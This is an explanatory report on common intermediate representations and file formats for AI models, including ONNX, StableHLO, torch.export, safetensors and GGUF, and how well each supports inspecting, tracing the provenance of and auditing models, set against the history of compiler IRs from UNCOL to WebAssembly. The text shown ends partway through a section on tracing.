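# Common intermediate representations for AI models and their use in inspection and auditing

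## What is an intermediate representation, and what did it do for ordinary software?

An intermediate representation (IR) is a form that a program takes between the source code people write and the instructions a machine executes. Nearly all compilers, which translate source code into those instructions, use one. AI models have them too. A neural network is a series of mathematical operations on arrays of numbers, whatever software its developers used, and a file can record that series in a form that isn't tied to any one program. A common representation is one that several development tools can write and several other tools can read.

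Engineers built common representations for AI mostly so that models could move easily between programs and run fast on many kinds of chip. A newer question is whether these representations could also help outsiders inspect models, trace their origins and audit them, without separate tools for each program used to build them. Software developers have pursued a similar goal for ordinary programs for nearly seventy years, with mixed results.

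### A small network, written out

Neural networks work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape and number type. A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a tensor of 10,000 brightness values. A sentence becomes a tensor when a program replaces its words, or pieces of words, with numbers. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are also stored in tensors.

An operator is a kind of calculation on tensors, such as matrix multiplication. A computational graph describes a whole model as operators and the tensors that pass between them. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving statements about neural networks, gives the usual definition, in which nodes are primitive operations, edges carry tensors, and no path leads back to where it started. Because there are no loops, a program can always order the operations so that each comes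 after those whose results it needs.

A network with two layers is enough to show this. Its input is x = (1, 2), and it has eight weights: W1 = [[1, −1], [2, 0]], b1 = (0, 1) and W2 = (1, 2). Its formula is W2·ReLU(W1·x + b1), where ReLU is an operator that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. As a list of steps:

```
h1 = MatMul(W1, x)  = (1·1 − 1·2, 2·1 + 0·2) = (−1, 2)
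h2 = Add(h1, b1)    = (−1 + 0, 2 + 1)        = (−1, 3)
h3 = ReLU(h2)       = (0, 3)
y  = MatMul(W2, h3) = 1·0 + 2·3              = 6
```

Every name on the left gets its value once and keeps it, a rule compiler writers call static single assignment. In ordinary code, a variable called "total" may change many times, and a reader has to work out which value it held at a given moment. Here, a reader can see where h3 came from by looking at one line. George and colleagues adopt the rule because it makes evaluation deterministic and lets a proof proceed down the list node by node.

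A reader of the graph can also notice changes that a tester might miss. Suppose someone swaps the second and third steps, so that ReLU comes before the addition. The answer for x = (1, 2) is still 6, because the two networks differ only on inputs whose first number is negative. At x = (−1, 0), for example, the original network returns 0 and the altered one returns 2. A tester who fed both networks only pixel brightnesses, which are never negative, would never find the difference, but a reader could easily see in the graph that the steps were swapped.

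Developers seldom write graphs by hand. They build and train models in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and may then hand the finished model to a runtime, a leaner program that only executes models. Converting a model in a framework into a graph in another format is called export. Translating the graph further, towards the instructions of a particular chip, is called lowering. During lowering, a compiler often fuses operators for speed. It could merge the first three steps above into one, and the program would then never store h1 and h2 in memory as separate tensors. The answer would still be 6, but an inspector could not read h2 from the running program.

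### Forty translators or thirteen

Suppose developers use five frameworks and want to run models on eight targets, where a target is a kind of chip or runtime. If every pair needs its own translator, someone has to write 5 × 8 = 40 of them. An intermediate representation reduces this to 5 + 8 = 13, because each framework needs only one translator into it and each target needs only one out of it. In general, for M frameworks and N targets, the count goes from M×N to M+N. With two frameworks and two targets there is no reduction, but the reduction grows as the numbers do. Adding a sixth framework to the example requires eight more translators without an intermediate representation and one with it.

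Cyphers, Bansal and colleagues (2018) made this case for AI in *Intel nGraph*. They described what they called direct optimization, in which engineers tuned each framework separately for each hardware platform, so the work grew with the number of frameworks multiplied by the number of platforms. They proposed a shared IR instead, with a bridge from each framework and a code generator for each platform. ONNX, an open format for exchanging models, is based on much the same argument.

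The same arithmetic applies to oversight if the eight targets are inspection tools. But both sides have to agree on the list of operations. Cyphers and colleagues criticised a rival project, NNVM, for leaving that list open, which made front ends and back ends incompatible. The intermediate representation also has to preserve everything about the model that the inspection tool needs, and meeting this kind of requirement caused most of the trouble in the history of compilers.

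### UNCOL

The idea of an intermediate representation is almost as old as compilers. In August 1958 a committee of SHARE, an association of IBM computer users, proposed a universal computer-oriented language, or UNCOL, to stand between the languages people used to state problems and the languages of the machines. The committee did not claim to have invented the concept, and HOPL's *UNCOL*, an entry in an online catalogue of programming languages, quotes a remark that many people had discussed it independently as early as 1954.

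Two months later, Conway's *Proposal for an UNCOL* offered a worked-out candidate. It reduced programs to two kinds of instruction: move a value from one storage place to another, and execute an operation. In its plainest form, the calculation Y = (B × C) + D took eight lines, six of them moves. Conway kept the language simple because, while programming a compiler for the Univac I, he had tried several intermediate languages and found that the simpler the imaginary machine, the tighter the code he could produce for the real one. He concluded that a language with no bias towards any computer would also be an efficient one.

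He admitted that nobody could list everything a good UNCOL needed, because a new machine might use a programming method different from all those in use. The scheme would be fully general only if the translators at both ends had some way to establish a common set of legitimate operations. Formats for AI models meet the same need with an operator set, which is a versioned list of the operators the format defines.

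*Three reports of the UNCOL Committee* (Steel and Comfort, 1960) shows that the committee was still at work in the early 1960s. In a 1961 abstract, reproduced in *UNCOL*, a page of notes on OSdata.com, Thomas Steel narrowed the language to features he expected to be in general use over the next decade. He predicted that anything broader would end in "elegant, impractical results". He had reason to be careful, because by his count manufacturers and laboratories had been building about thirty different types of computer a year since 1952.

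Even the restricted version never came into use. The OSdata page also quotes Stavros Macrakis, who in 1993 listed the inventions that UNCOL would have needed first. There was no standard code for letters and symbols, so the designers would have had to define one, and one proposal had more than 500 characters. Records and pointers, which later languages routinely used to organise data, were new or did not exist.

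That explanation attributes the failure to bad timing. Levine (2003), in *UNCOL again, was A microcontroller-centric, target-neutral*, a newsgroup post, blamed the idea itself. After fifty years, he wrote, nobody knew how to design a language expressive enough for an interesting range of source languages and abstract enough to compile into efficient code on a wide range of machines. He wrote that such projects usually start well, with a few similar languages and a few similar machines, but each new language or machine then adds special cases to the intermediate form until it becomes unmanageable. *Questions, concerns about ANDF*, a 1989 post about a later attempt by the Open Software Foundation, suggests that the variety of programming languages had probably caused more problems than the variety of machines.

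Neural networks seem close to Levine's easy case. Frameworks differ in style, but most of what they produce is large matrix multiplications plus a fairly small set of other operators, with no pointers or record types. This favours a common form for AI, and UNCOL's failure should not count too heavily against one. Levine's warning about special cases still applies, because researchers keep inventing operators and number types, and someone has to decide whether to add each one to the common form.

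### LLVM IR

LLVM, a project with narrower aims, eventually achieved the M+N saving. It is a collection of open-source compiler components. Clang, a compiler for C and C++, and rustc, the compiler for Rust, both translate programs into LLVM IR, and shared code then optimises the result and generates instructions for many processors. Someone who designs a new language can write one translator into LLVM IR and get the same optimisations and processor support without further work.

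Gohman (2011), in *LLVM IR is a compiler IR*, argued on the project's mailing list that LLVM IR would not serve as a format for storing programs and shipping them to any machine. Some features are specific to one family of processors, such as an 80-bit number type for x86 chips. Others look portable but depend on the back end, the part of the compiler that generates code for one processor. For example, the back end determines the widest integer a program may use. Some back ends also departed from IEEE 754, the standard for arithmetic on fractional numbers, to gain speed.

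His more basic objection was that the language is vague. LLVM IR has undefined behaviour, which means that programs must follow certain rules and no document describes what happens if they break one. The program may crash, or it may corrupt data and keep running. Gohman had tried to write formal definitions for parts of the IR but got stuck on edge cases that nobody wanted to fix. The vagueness is partly deliberate. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM*, a paper on the design of the IR, reports some form of undefined behaviour in every optimising compiler it examined, including Intel's and Microsoft's, and explains that one purpose is to permit useful transformations.

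Gohman's third complaint, the most relevant to inspection, is that LLVM IR breaks the larger ideas of a programming language into many small instructions. Some of Apple's transformations depended on the meaning of Objective-C, so they had to reconstruct that meaning from the lowered code, using reasoning that worked on Clang's output but might fail on another compiler's. Anyone who receives an AI model only after it has been lowered has to do a similar reconstruction.

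In *LLVM IR is a compiler IR*, a reply on the same day, LLVM's founder Lattner (2011) agreed with almost every point but not with the conclusion. He attributed much of the problem to C. A C compiler has to know the target's calling conventions, the rules by which one piece of compiled code passes values to another, and an IR cannot hide details that C itself exposes. He conceded that LLVM IR does not let a computer verify that a program is safe before running it, whereas Java bytecode, the IR of the Java language, does. He said extra programming could not close this gap.

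A file that runs on another machine may still not load in five years. One participant in the 2011 discussion called bitcode, the binary form of LLVM IR, useless for archives, because a file only a few months out of step with the software would not load. Sands (2011), in *LLVM IR is a compiler IR*, replied that for released versions this sounded like a bug. Angermann (2016), in *Changes to the Developer Policy / IR Backwards Compatibility*, noted that the written policy had become more generous. The developers had promised that bitcode would stay readable through its own major version and the first release of the next, and they now said that the current version would load any bitcode since version 3.0. They promised no compatibility for the text form. Northover (2019), in *Compatibility of .ll file among different versions of LLVM*, advised a user to process text files with the version that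 had generated them, and added that the developers reserved the right to break compatibility for old bitcode too.

Where LLVM's developers and outside researchers have defined the IR's meaning precisely, they can check it in ways that testing does not allow. The tool Alive2, for example, uses a theorem prover to check whether a piece of optimised IR is a correct replacement for the original. *Alive2 Part 2*, a blog post about running the tool on LLVM's own tests, reports that many of the bugs it exposed were optimisations that went wrong only for some inputs, and that developers had already fixed many of them. More than a quarter of the reports would disappear if the developers removed the vague "undef" value, which stands for any number the compiler chooses.

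### WebAssembly

In his message, Lattner mentioned engineers on the Native Client project who wanted to use LLVM IR as a portable format. Google, which ran the project, shipped a frozen subset of LLVM IR for its Chrome browser. In 2017 it announced that it would drop this format for WebAssembly, which engineers from the main browser makers had designed together.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format for an imaginary machine. Its formal specification includes rules for which modules (the units in which code travels) are valid, and a browser applies those rules before it runs anything. This is the kind of check that Lattner had found missing in LLVM IR. Other rules define how each instruction changes the machine's state. Researchers have since written these definitions out in proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, and proved that a valid module never reaches a state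 for which the rules provide no next step. In the process, they found mistakes in a draft of the specification, which its editors corrected. Behavior can still vary between machines, but only in known places, such as the exact bits that represent the result of an impossible calculation, or whether a request for more memory succeeds.

A valid module can still be harmful, for example by mining cryptocurrency on a visitor's computer. A module can open a file or send a message only by calling functions that the surrounding program supplies, and a reader who has only the module cannot tell what those functions do.

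### Lifting machine code

Security analysts use IRs to study programs that have already been compiled. Often they have only machine code, copied from a router for instance, with no source code and no help from the manufacturer. The router may have a MIPS or ARM processor, while the analyst's last case ran on x86, and the instruction sets differ considerably. Lifting translates machine code into an IR, so that one analysis tool can handle all of them. Ghidra, a tool that the US National Security Agency released to the public in 2019, lifts code into an IR called P-code. The open-source tool angr uses VEX, an IR from the debugging tool Valgrind.

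A lifter writes out the side effects of machine instructions as separate steps. On an x86 chip, for example, the instruction that adds two numbers also sets several one-bit flags, one of which records overflow, and a later instruction may depend on them. On an ARM chip, the basic addition instruction doesn't change the flags, but a variant of it does. Once these effects are explicit, an analyst can run the same check on programs for either chip, such as whether a length received over the network can overflow before the program uses it to reserve memory. The tool that traces values from step to step doesn't need any information specific to either chip.

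Lifting cannot restore what the compiler discarded. Manufacturers usually strip the names of variables and functions from the file before release. Types disappear too, so four bytes in memory may be a number, an address or four letters. Intent is even harder to recover, since an analyst may find code that compares a user's input with a fixed string and still have to judge whether the string is a forgotten test password or a deliberate back door. Lifters also have faults, because somebody has to describe the effect of every instruction, and one wrong description will cause errors in every analysis that relies on it.

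An exported AI graph preserves more structure than lifted machine code. It still contains matrix multiplications, with their shapes, where machine code would have loops over memory addresses. But it doesn't have the same advantage for recovering intent, because the −1 in W1 came from training and never had a name, whereas a programmer gave ordinary software names such as check_password before the compiler discarded them.

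### What the benefits depended on

Sharing an IR reduced the number of translators needed because many compilers adopted it. UNCOL could have offered the same saving, but it had no users. LLVM achieved the saving while it still made only limited guarantees about bitcode compatibility and parts of its IR had no exact definition. This worked because the parts of a compiler usually come from the same release, so the IR often has to last only a few seconds between stages.

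People need a stable format to open old files with new tools, or to compare a file with a record made years before. LLVM's developers eventually promised stability for bitcode but not for the text format. Browser makers take stability more seriously for WebAssembly, because a change that stopped old modules from running would break websites that nobody maintains any more.

Claims about every possible run of a program depended on precise semantics, the rules that define what the program means. Alive2 relies on them to compare two versions of a piece of code, and so does the browser's check on a WebAssembly module. A lifter is only as accurate as its account of each instruction. Wide use did not make up for vague semantics, since "undef" was still making Alive2's results less clear when LLVM IR was already very widely used.

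An AI format could therefore work well for moving models around and still be a poor basis for oversight. WebAssembly is the only precedent here with all of these properties, and its circumstances were unusual. Only a few browser makers had to agree, they could design the format from scratch, and the danger of running strangers' code gave them a strong reason to define it precisely.

### Inspection, provenance tracking and auditing

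Inspection means examining the model itself to find out what it contains and computes. In the small network above, an inspector can work out that if both inputs lie between 0 and 2, the output lies between 2 and 12. For such inputs the formula reduces to 4x₁ + 2, plus x₁ − x₂ whenever that difference is positive. This conclusion covers infinitely many inputs and needs no test runs. Inspection depends most on precise semantics, because the conclusion holds only if MatMul, Add and ReLU mean what the inspector thinks they mean.

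Provenance tracking establishes which data and code went into a model, which earlier model (if any) supplied its starting weights, and who carried out each step. Two developers could arrive at the same eight weights by different routes, and no calculation on those weights would show which route each developer took. Tracking therefore requires records from outside the calculation and a way to tie them to a particular file. It benefits most from a format that stays the same over the years.

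An auditor judges whether a system, and often the conduct of the people responsible for it, meets a stated requirement, and others must be able to rely on that judgement. Suppose the network controls a valve that must never receive a setting above 12. The inspector's bound is useful evidence, but the auditor must also find out whether the inputs stay between 0 and 2, who is answerable if they do not, and whether the network in the valve controller is the one the inspector read. George and colleagues warn that in current practice someone can prove a property of one artefact while the deployed system executes another. Wide adoption of a common format would help auditors in particular, since someone who visits many firms cannot learn a new format at each.

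## Which common formats for AI models exist, and what does each record?

Some AI model formats, such as ONNX, StableHLO and PyTorch's torch.export, record the computational graph as well as the weights, so a reader who knows the format can work out what the model computes. Others, such as Safetensors and GGUF, record the weights and a description of them, but the steps of the calculation are in the program that loads the file. Most language models that anyone can download come in Safetensors or GGUF.

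### The parts of an ONNX file

Facebook and Microsoft launched ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) in 2017, and the LF AI & Data Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation, now hosts it. An ONNX file is a set of nested records. The two-layer network from the start of this report would look roughly like this, with ONNX's own names for most of the fields:

```
model
  ir_version:     10
  opset_import:   default operator set, version 21
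  producer_name:  example-exporter
  domain:         org.example
  graph "small_network"
    input:        x   float32 [2]
    initializer:  W1  float32 [2,2]   1, -1, 2, 0
                  b1  float32 [2]     0, 1
                  W2  float32 [2]     1, 2
    node:         MatMul (W1, x)   -> h1
                  Add    (h1, b1)  -> h2
                  Relu   (h2)      -> h3
                  MatMul (W2, h3)  -> y
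    output:       y   float32 []
```

The outermost record in an ONNX file, the model, lists the version of the ONNX format, the operator sets the model uses and the tool that produced the file. It can also include the model's version number and a plain-language description. According to ONNX's specification, a program reads these fields first to find out whether it can run the model.

The model contains a graph, which must declare the type and number of dimensions of every input and output but can leave the sizes of those dimensions unspecified. For example, an image classifier might accept a tensor of shape [N, 3, 224, 224], for N colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. N stands for the same number throughout the graph, so a tool can tell without running the model that two tensors have the same number of rows.

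Each node names an operator, its inputs and its outputs. The file doesn't list edges separately, so the edge from Add to Relu exists because h2 is an output of Add and an input of Relu. Nodes can also have attributes, which are settings that stay constant while the model runs, such as the axis an operator sums along. An attribute can also be a whole graph. In ONNX, an If node has one graph for each outcome, and a Loop node has a graph that the runtime executes repeatedly. The outer graph still has no cycles. The inner graphs can use the outer graph's values, so someone tracing h2 through a large model may have to look inside them.

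The weights are in a list of initializers. Inspectors need to check whether any initializer has the same name as one of the graph's inputs, because its value is then only a default, and the runtime may let the calling program supply another. If the exporter had also listed W2 among the inputs above, someone could run the network with W2 = (1, 200) without changing the file, and the upper bound of 12 on its output would no longer hold.

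An ONNX model can also store large tensors in a separate file. Large models generally have to do this, because ONNX uses the Protocol Buffers encoding, which limits a single file to 2 gigabytes. The ONNX file records the other file's name and, optionally, a SHA-1 digest, a short fingerprint computed from that file's contents. If the digest is missing, someone could replace the weights without changing the ONNX file.

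### Operator sets and functions

An ONNX operator set defines what names such as MatMul, Add and Relu mean. Each set is identified by a domain, which looks like a reversed web address, and a version number. Definitions can change between versions. For example, Softmax turns a group of numbers into positive values that add up to 1, but its default grouping changed in version 13 of the default set. If a Softmax node has no axis setting, earlier versions treat a tensor of shape [2, 3, 4] as two groups of 12 numbers, while later versions, starting with 13, treat it as six groups of four. A reader who ignored the version number could therefore misunderstand what the model computes.

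ONNX keeps the old definitions when operators change. The specification forbids later operator sets from altering an operator that has reached stable status. ONNX's contributor guide nevertheless explains how to update one. The revised operator gets a new version number, and the old definition moves to an archive file. If the behaviour changed, the contributor also writes an adapter that converts older models. Nobody can retire an operator until a replacement exists.

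The guide also requires that a proposed new operator come from a real model, that at least one well-known framework already implement it, and that two contributors from the group responsible for operators approve it. Conway thought an UNCOL would need this kind of procedure for agreeing on legitimate operations. The process can be slow. Attention, the core operation in nearly all language models since 2017, entered the default set only in 2025. Until then, exporters had to write it out in smaller operators or use one from outside the standard.

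In ONNX, a proposed operation should be defined as a function if it can be expressed with existing operators. A function has a body, which is a small graph that shows how to compute it from simpler steps. Developers can also put their own functions into a model file, and a runtime that doesn't recognise one can execute its body. But the specification lets a runtime use its own faster implementation instead, so an inspector can learn from the body what the function is supposed to compute but can't assume that the same steps will run.

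### Custom operators

Anyone can create an operator set under their own domain and use it in a model. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running ONNX models, includes many custom operators under the domain com.microsoft, among them several fast versions of attention. A custom operator is sometimes the only option, because the contributors' guide excludes an operator from the standard if its proposer cannot share the model that needs it.

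Suppose a firm replaces ReLU in the small network with an operator of its own:

```
node:   com.example.Gate (h2) -> h3
```

The file can still follow all the rules of the format. An inspector can see that Gate takes one tensor and produces another, but not how it computes the second from the first. Gate might match ReLU on every input, or on every input except one that the firm chose in advance. The instructions are in compiled code that the firm distributes separately, if at all. A tool that calculates bounds would have to stop at this node because it has no rule for calculating the range of h3.

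An inspector who lacks the firm's library also cannot test the model by running it, because the specification requires a runtime to support all the operators in a set or reject the model.

ONNX has a partial remedy in principle, because each operator set is supposed to have a machine-readable document that lists its operators. According to the specification, however, no known implementation processes these documents. Even if one did, the entry for Gate would contain little more than its name, its version, whether it is experimental or stable, and an explanation written for people. A function body would help much more, and a firm that wanted outsiders to inspect its model could supply one whenever the operation can be built from standard operators.

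### Metadata and training information

ONNX's metadata_props field holds name-value pairs, and developers can put anything there. ONNX defines only two standard entries, the model's author and its licence. Since version 10 of the format, individual nodes, functions and graphs can have entries too. PyTorch's exporter uses them to record which lines of source code a node came from, which could save an inspector a lot of guessing. The format doesn't check whether any of these entries are true.

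Version 7 added an optional field called training_info. It describes the training calculation with two graphs. One sets the starting weights, and the other uses a batch of examples to update those weights. A runtime that only executes finished models can ignore the field. ONNX's project page lists inference, or running finished models, as the project's current focus.

The name training_info could mislead an auditor, because the field holds instructions for training the model but has no place to list the data the developers used or the earlier model they started from. Two people could run the same instructions on different data and publish files with identical training_info.

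### MLIR and StableHLO

MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), part of the LLVM project, is a toolkit for building intermediate representations and has no single fixed list of AI operators. It organizes operations and types into named groups called dialects, each with rules for their use, and one program can mix several dialects. A compiler lowers a model by rewriting it from one dialect into another. For example, a matrix multiplication might become a set of loops and then a long series of instructions that closely resemble LLVM IR. Because the model is in MLIR at all of these stages, an inspector needs to know which dialects it uses to tell how much of the original structure is left.

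StableHLO, maintained by the OpenXLA project, is a dialect near the top of this sequence, and its operations act on whole tensors. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Ecosystem* describes it as a portability layer between frameworks, such as JAX, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and compilers, such as XLA and IREE. OpenXLA has written specifications for all of StableHLO's roughly 100 operations and provides a reference interpreter. The interpreter executes models directly so that compiler writers can compare their compilers' results with its output.

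Many of the operations are smaller than those of ONNX. StableHLO has no ReLU, so the middle of the small network becomes:

```
%h2   = stablehlo.add %h1, %b1 : tensor<2xf32>
%zero = stablehlo.constant dense<0.0> : tensor<2xf32>
%h3   = stablehlo.maximum %h2, %zero : tensor<2xf32>
```

The result is the same because ReLU takes the larger of a number and zero. An inspector has fewer operators to learn but a longer graph to read, and has to recognise familiar operations from their parts. This is a mild form of Gohman's complaint that LLVM IR breaks larger ideas into small instructions.

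Composites reduce the problem by letting a developer wrap a group of operations under one name and keep the full breakdown alongside it, much as an ONNX function does. OpenXLA's *StableHLO roadmap* reports work in 2024 that lets the compiler replace any composite it doesn't recognise with the full breakdown. StableHLO also has an operation called custom_call, which records only the name of some outside code and its inputs, so an inspector can't see what that code does, as with com.example.Gate. By default, JAX exports a model with a custom call only if the call is on a list that JAX's developers have promised to keep stable.

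A StableHLO file can include weights as constants, but JAX programs normally take them as inputs, so the file often contains no weights. The format has no special field for training, but a file may still contain a training step, because the calculation that updates the weights also consists of ordinary tensor operations.

StableHLO has the clearest promise of stability among these formats. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Compatibility* promises that a newer version of the library will interpret a saved file the same way as the version that wrote it, provided the two versions are less than five years apart. An older version can also read files from a newer one if the two are up to two years apart and the files don't use features that the older one lacks.

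StableHLO's developers keep this compatibility promise with a second dialect, VHLO, which includes every version of every operation. OpenXLA's *The VHLO Dialect* gives the example of an operation that gained an attribute in version 0.11.0. VHLO has both forms of the operation, while StableHLO has only the latest. To write a file that an older program can read, the software converts the model to VHLO and downgrades each operation to the version that program supports.

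Five years is longer than LLVM's developers first offered for bitcode, but it may be too short for some audits. A medical device can stay in use longer, so its manufacturer would have to convert the model before the five years end or archive the model with a copy of the old library.

### torch.export

PyTorch models are Python programs, so they can do things that a graph of tensor operations can't represent, such as reading a file or asking the user a question. The function torch.export.export() takes a model and some sample inputs and records the tensor operations the model performs on them. It returns an ExportedProgram, which contains a graph of these operations, the model's weights and a set of conditions on the inputs.

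Most of Python's loops and branches disappear during export. If a program passes its input through 12 layers in a loop, the graph contains the 12 layers one after another. If a setting such as "debug" switches a step on, the graph contains only what the program does with the setting's value at the time of export. The exported model can therefore do less than the original program, which makes it easier to inspect, but an inspector who has only the export cannot tell what the other branch contained.

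Choices that depend on the data are harder to export. PyTorch's *torch export nightly tutorial* gives the example of a function that tests whether the sum of its input is greater than zero. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, can handle this with a "graph break", in which it hands that part of the work back to Python and then continues. An exported graph has to run without Python, so torch.export cannot do the same. The developer must rewrite the code with an explicit conditional operator, which puts both branches into the graph. This helps inspectors, because the graph then shows everything that could happen at that point.

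The exported graph includes conditions on its inputs because the exporter works only from sample inputs. If the sample has eight rows, the graph by default accepts only inputs with eight rows. The developer can declare that the number of rows may vary, and the exporter then records any limits within which the graph is still valid, such as 2 to 64 rows. PyTorch's documentation calls torch.export sound for this reason, in contrast to an older tool, torch.jit.trace.

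The operators in the graph come from ATen, PyTorch's library of tensor operations. According to Mintlify's copy of the documentation, the graph uses their functional form, in which no operator overwrites its inputs. This gives a reader the same benefit as static single assignment. ATen has many more operators than StableHLO, with over 2,000 counting the variants for different arguments. PyTorch can reduce the graph further to a core set of a couple of hundred operators. Custom operators can remain as single nodes, and a reader of the graph knows no more about them than about Gate.

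An ExportedProgram is often converted to another format. PyTorch's newer ONNX exporter starts from one, and so does ExecuTorch, the project's software for phones and small devices. This may explain why PyTorch's documentation has warned that later versions may be unable to open programs saved with torch.export.

### Safetensors and GGUF

Hugging Face, a company that runs the largest public collection of AI models, developed safetensors as a simple and safe way to store weights. Before that, PyTorch users usually shared weights in Python's pickle format, and opening a pickle file can run code that an attacker has hidden in it. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header lists the tensors, and the rest of the file consists of their values. For the small network, the header could be:

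```
{"W1": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2,2], "data_offsets": [0,16]},
 "b1": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2],   "data_offsets": [16,24]},
 "W2": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2],   "data_offsets": [24,32]}}
```

After it come 32 bytes, four for each of the eight weights. The header may also include free-form notes.

This file doesn't record the matrix multiplication, addition or ReLU. The original network and the altered one, with ReLU before the addition, would have byte-for-byte identical safetensors files. An inspector needs the program to know which network a developer is using. For models on Hugging Face, this usually means a configuration file, which gives the model's type and dimensions, and the Python library Transformers, which contains the code for each type. Some developers supply their own Python code with the weights.

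GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. It holds more than safetensors does. Besides the tensors, it stores metadata, including the number of layers, the longest text the model can handle and the name of its architecture (the network's general design, such as "llama"). It also includes the tokenizer, the table and rules that turn text into numbers. ONNX exports of language models usually put the tokenizer in a separate file.

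GGUF files come in many degrees of quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits. One common scheme, Q4_0, divides the weights into groups of 32. Each weight becomes a whole number from 0 to 15, and each group shares one scaling factor. The program recovers a weight by subtracting 8 and multiplying by that factor. A group takes 18 bytes, compared with 64 for 16-bit numbers. The file records the scheme only as a code number, so a reader has to get the formula from elsewhere.

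When llama.cpp opens a GGUF file, it reads the architecture's name and runs its own code for building that architecture's graph. If it has no code for that name, it can't load the model. Someone who invents a new architecture has to get it added to llama.cpp, or distribute a modified copy, before anyone can use the file. The entire model is therefore like a custom operator, except that llama.cpp is open source, so anyone can read the code. An inspector would still need to know which version of llama.cpp the developer ran, because the code for an architecture can change while the file stays the same.

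### Earlier attempts

The Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF) is one of several other common formats. The Khronos Group, an industry body best known for graphics standards such as OpenGL, published it in 2018. NNEF stores the graph as readable text and each weight tensor in a separate binary file. Khronos wrote a careful specification with hardware makers in mind, but most framework developers supported ONNX. NNEF still has some users, including the audio company Sonos, whose runtime, tract, can read it.

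MMdnn was a Microsoft project from about the same time. It converted models among Caffe, CNTK, MXNet, Keras, PyTorch and other frameworks through its own intermediate representation. Microsoft stopped developing it around 2020, and Caffe, CNTK and MXNet are no longer under active development either.

Intel designed nGraph to serve every framework and every chip, so that M frameworks and N chips would need only M+N translators. Intel later absorbed it into OpenVINO, its software for running models on Intel chips. OpenVINO has its own graph format and also reads ONNX files.

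### The main formats compared

| | ONNX | StableHLO | torch.export | safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, only the architecture's name and dimensions |
| Weights | Yes, in the file or beside it | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes, often quantized |
| Training information | Optional instructions, no history | No special field | No special field | Free-form notes only | Optional notes, such as the base model |
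| Stability promise | Old operator definitions remain available; no fixed period | 5 years backward, 2 years forward | None for saved files | No fixed period | Version number in each file; no fixed period |
| Specification | Format and operators, mostly in prose | All operations, with a reference interpreter | PyTorch's documentation and code | Short description of the file layout | File layout and standard metadata |
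| Steward | LF AI & Data Foundation | OpenXLA | PyTorch Foundation | Began at Hugging Face | The ggml project, which also develops llama.cpp |
| Main users | Developers who deploy models on varied hardware, including Windows PCs | Framework and compiler developers | PyTorch developers preparing a model for deployment | People who publish and fine-tune open models | People who run language models on their own computers |

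### Adoption in late 2026

ONNX has the widest reach of the formats that record a graph. Microsoft's *Windows ML is generally available* (2025) presented Windows ML, a system for running AI models that is now included in Windows, as building on ONNX's momentum. According to Microsoft's spring 2026 documentation, Windows ML works with ONNX Runtime, which runs models converted to ONNX. A software company can therefore export a model once and run it on Windows computers with processors from several manufacturers.

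On 7 October 2026, Tarnouskaya (2026) announced in *AI Development on Windows* that Microsoft had added experimental support for llama.cpp, so that Windows ML can also run GGUF models. She explained that the developers of GGUF and llama.cpp move fast and that many people run new open models with these tools first. Programmers can now download a GGUF file from Hugging Face and run it in a few lines of code. She described such tools as an addition to Microsoft's production-grade software. Microsoft engineers have also been contributing to llama.cpp, including support for new architectures.

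Microsoft's decision suggests that people who want to try a new language model quickly care more about getting the file on release day than about having the graph in a standard form. The evidence is one experimental feature from one company, but Microsoft co-founded ONNX and has more reason than most to prefer it. Developers need to program a shared architecture into llama.cpp only once, and each new model that uses it then needs only its own set of weights.

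Two models that run through the same Windows software on the same computer may come in files that give an inspector very different amounts of information. A tool that reads ONNX graphs could examine one model directly, but it would need a graph from llama.cpp before it could examine the other. This is technically feasible because llama.cpp builds a graph in memory each time it runs a model, and a developer could write code to save that graph in a common format.

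## Does a model behave the same after translation?

A converted model usually makes the same decisions as the original if the converter has no relevant bug and the numbers keep their 32-bit precision. But developers often reduce the precision to 8 or 4 bits before deployment to save memory and time. This can change a few percent of individual decisions while barely affecting overall accuracy. Inspectors therefore need to know how a developer produced an exported graph before they apply findings from it to the original model.

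### The five stages of a converter

ONNX converters work in roughly five stages, according to *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2024). A converter loads the model as a graph, replaces each node with its ONNX equivalent, optimises the result, writes it to a file and validates it.

Loading is hardest for PyTorch models, because they are Python programs and the converter has to work out which tensor operations they perform. Node conversion is closer to ordinary translation. For example, PyTorch's torch.max can return both the largest value in each row of a tensor and its position, so the converter replaces it with two ONNX operators, ReduceMax for the values and ArgMax for the positions. The converter's author has to get many small details right, such as which position to return when the largest value occurs twice.

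During optimisation, the converter may fuse nodes, calculate constant parts of the graph in advance or delete nodes whose results are never used. Even a rewrite that is correct in ordinary arithmetic can change the result, because computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999 and the computer rounds it to −100,000,000.

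Writing the file rarely causes trouble. In the last stage, the converter checks that the file follows ONNX's rules, and it or the developer may also run the original and converted models on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The comparison needs a tolerance loose enough to ignore harmless rounding differences but tight enough to catch real faults, and engineers don't agree on one. PyTorch's exporter has used 0.0000001, while NNSmith, a tool that generates random networks for testing, uses 0.001.

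### Tracing

The simplest way to turn a Python program into a graph is to run it once on a sample input and write down each tensor operation it performs. This is called tracing. Suppose the developer of the small two-layer network adds a check to it:

```
h = ReLU(W1·x + b1)
if sum(x) > 0:
    return W2·h
else:
    return 0
```

If the sample input is (1, 2), the sum is 3, so the tracer records the calculation of h and then W2·h. The graph leaves out the check on the sum and the branch that returns 0. For the input (2, −3), the program returns 0 but the graph returns 15. If the developer had used (2, −3) as the sample, the graph would return 0 for every input, and an inspector might conclude that the model does nothing.

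PyTorch's documentation warns that a traced model runs the same operations whatever its input, and that tracing records no if-statements or loops. The tracer also prints a warning when a program turns a tensor into a true-or-false value, as the check above does. This warning, quoted in a reply in the PyTorch forum discussion *Scripting vs tracing*, says that the tracer will treat the value as a constant from then on.

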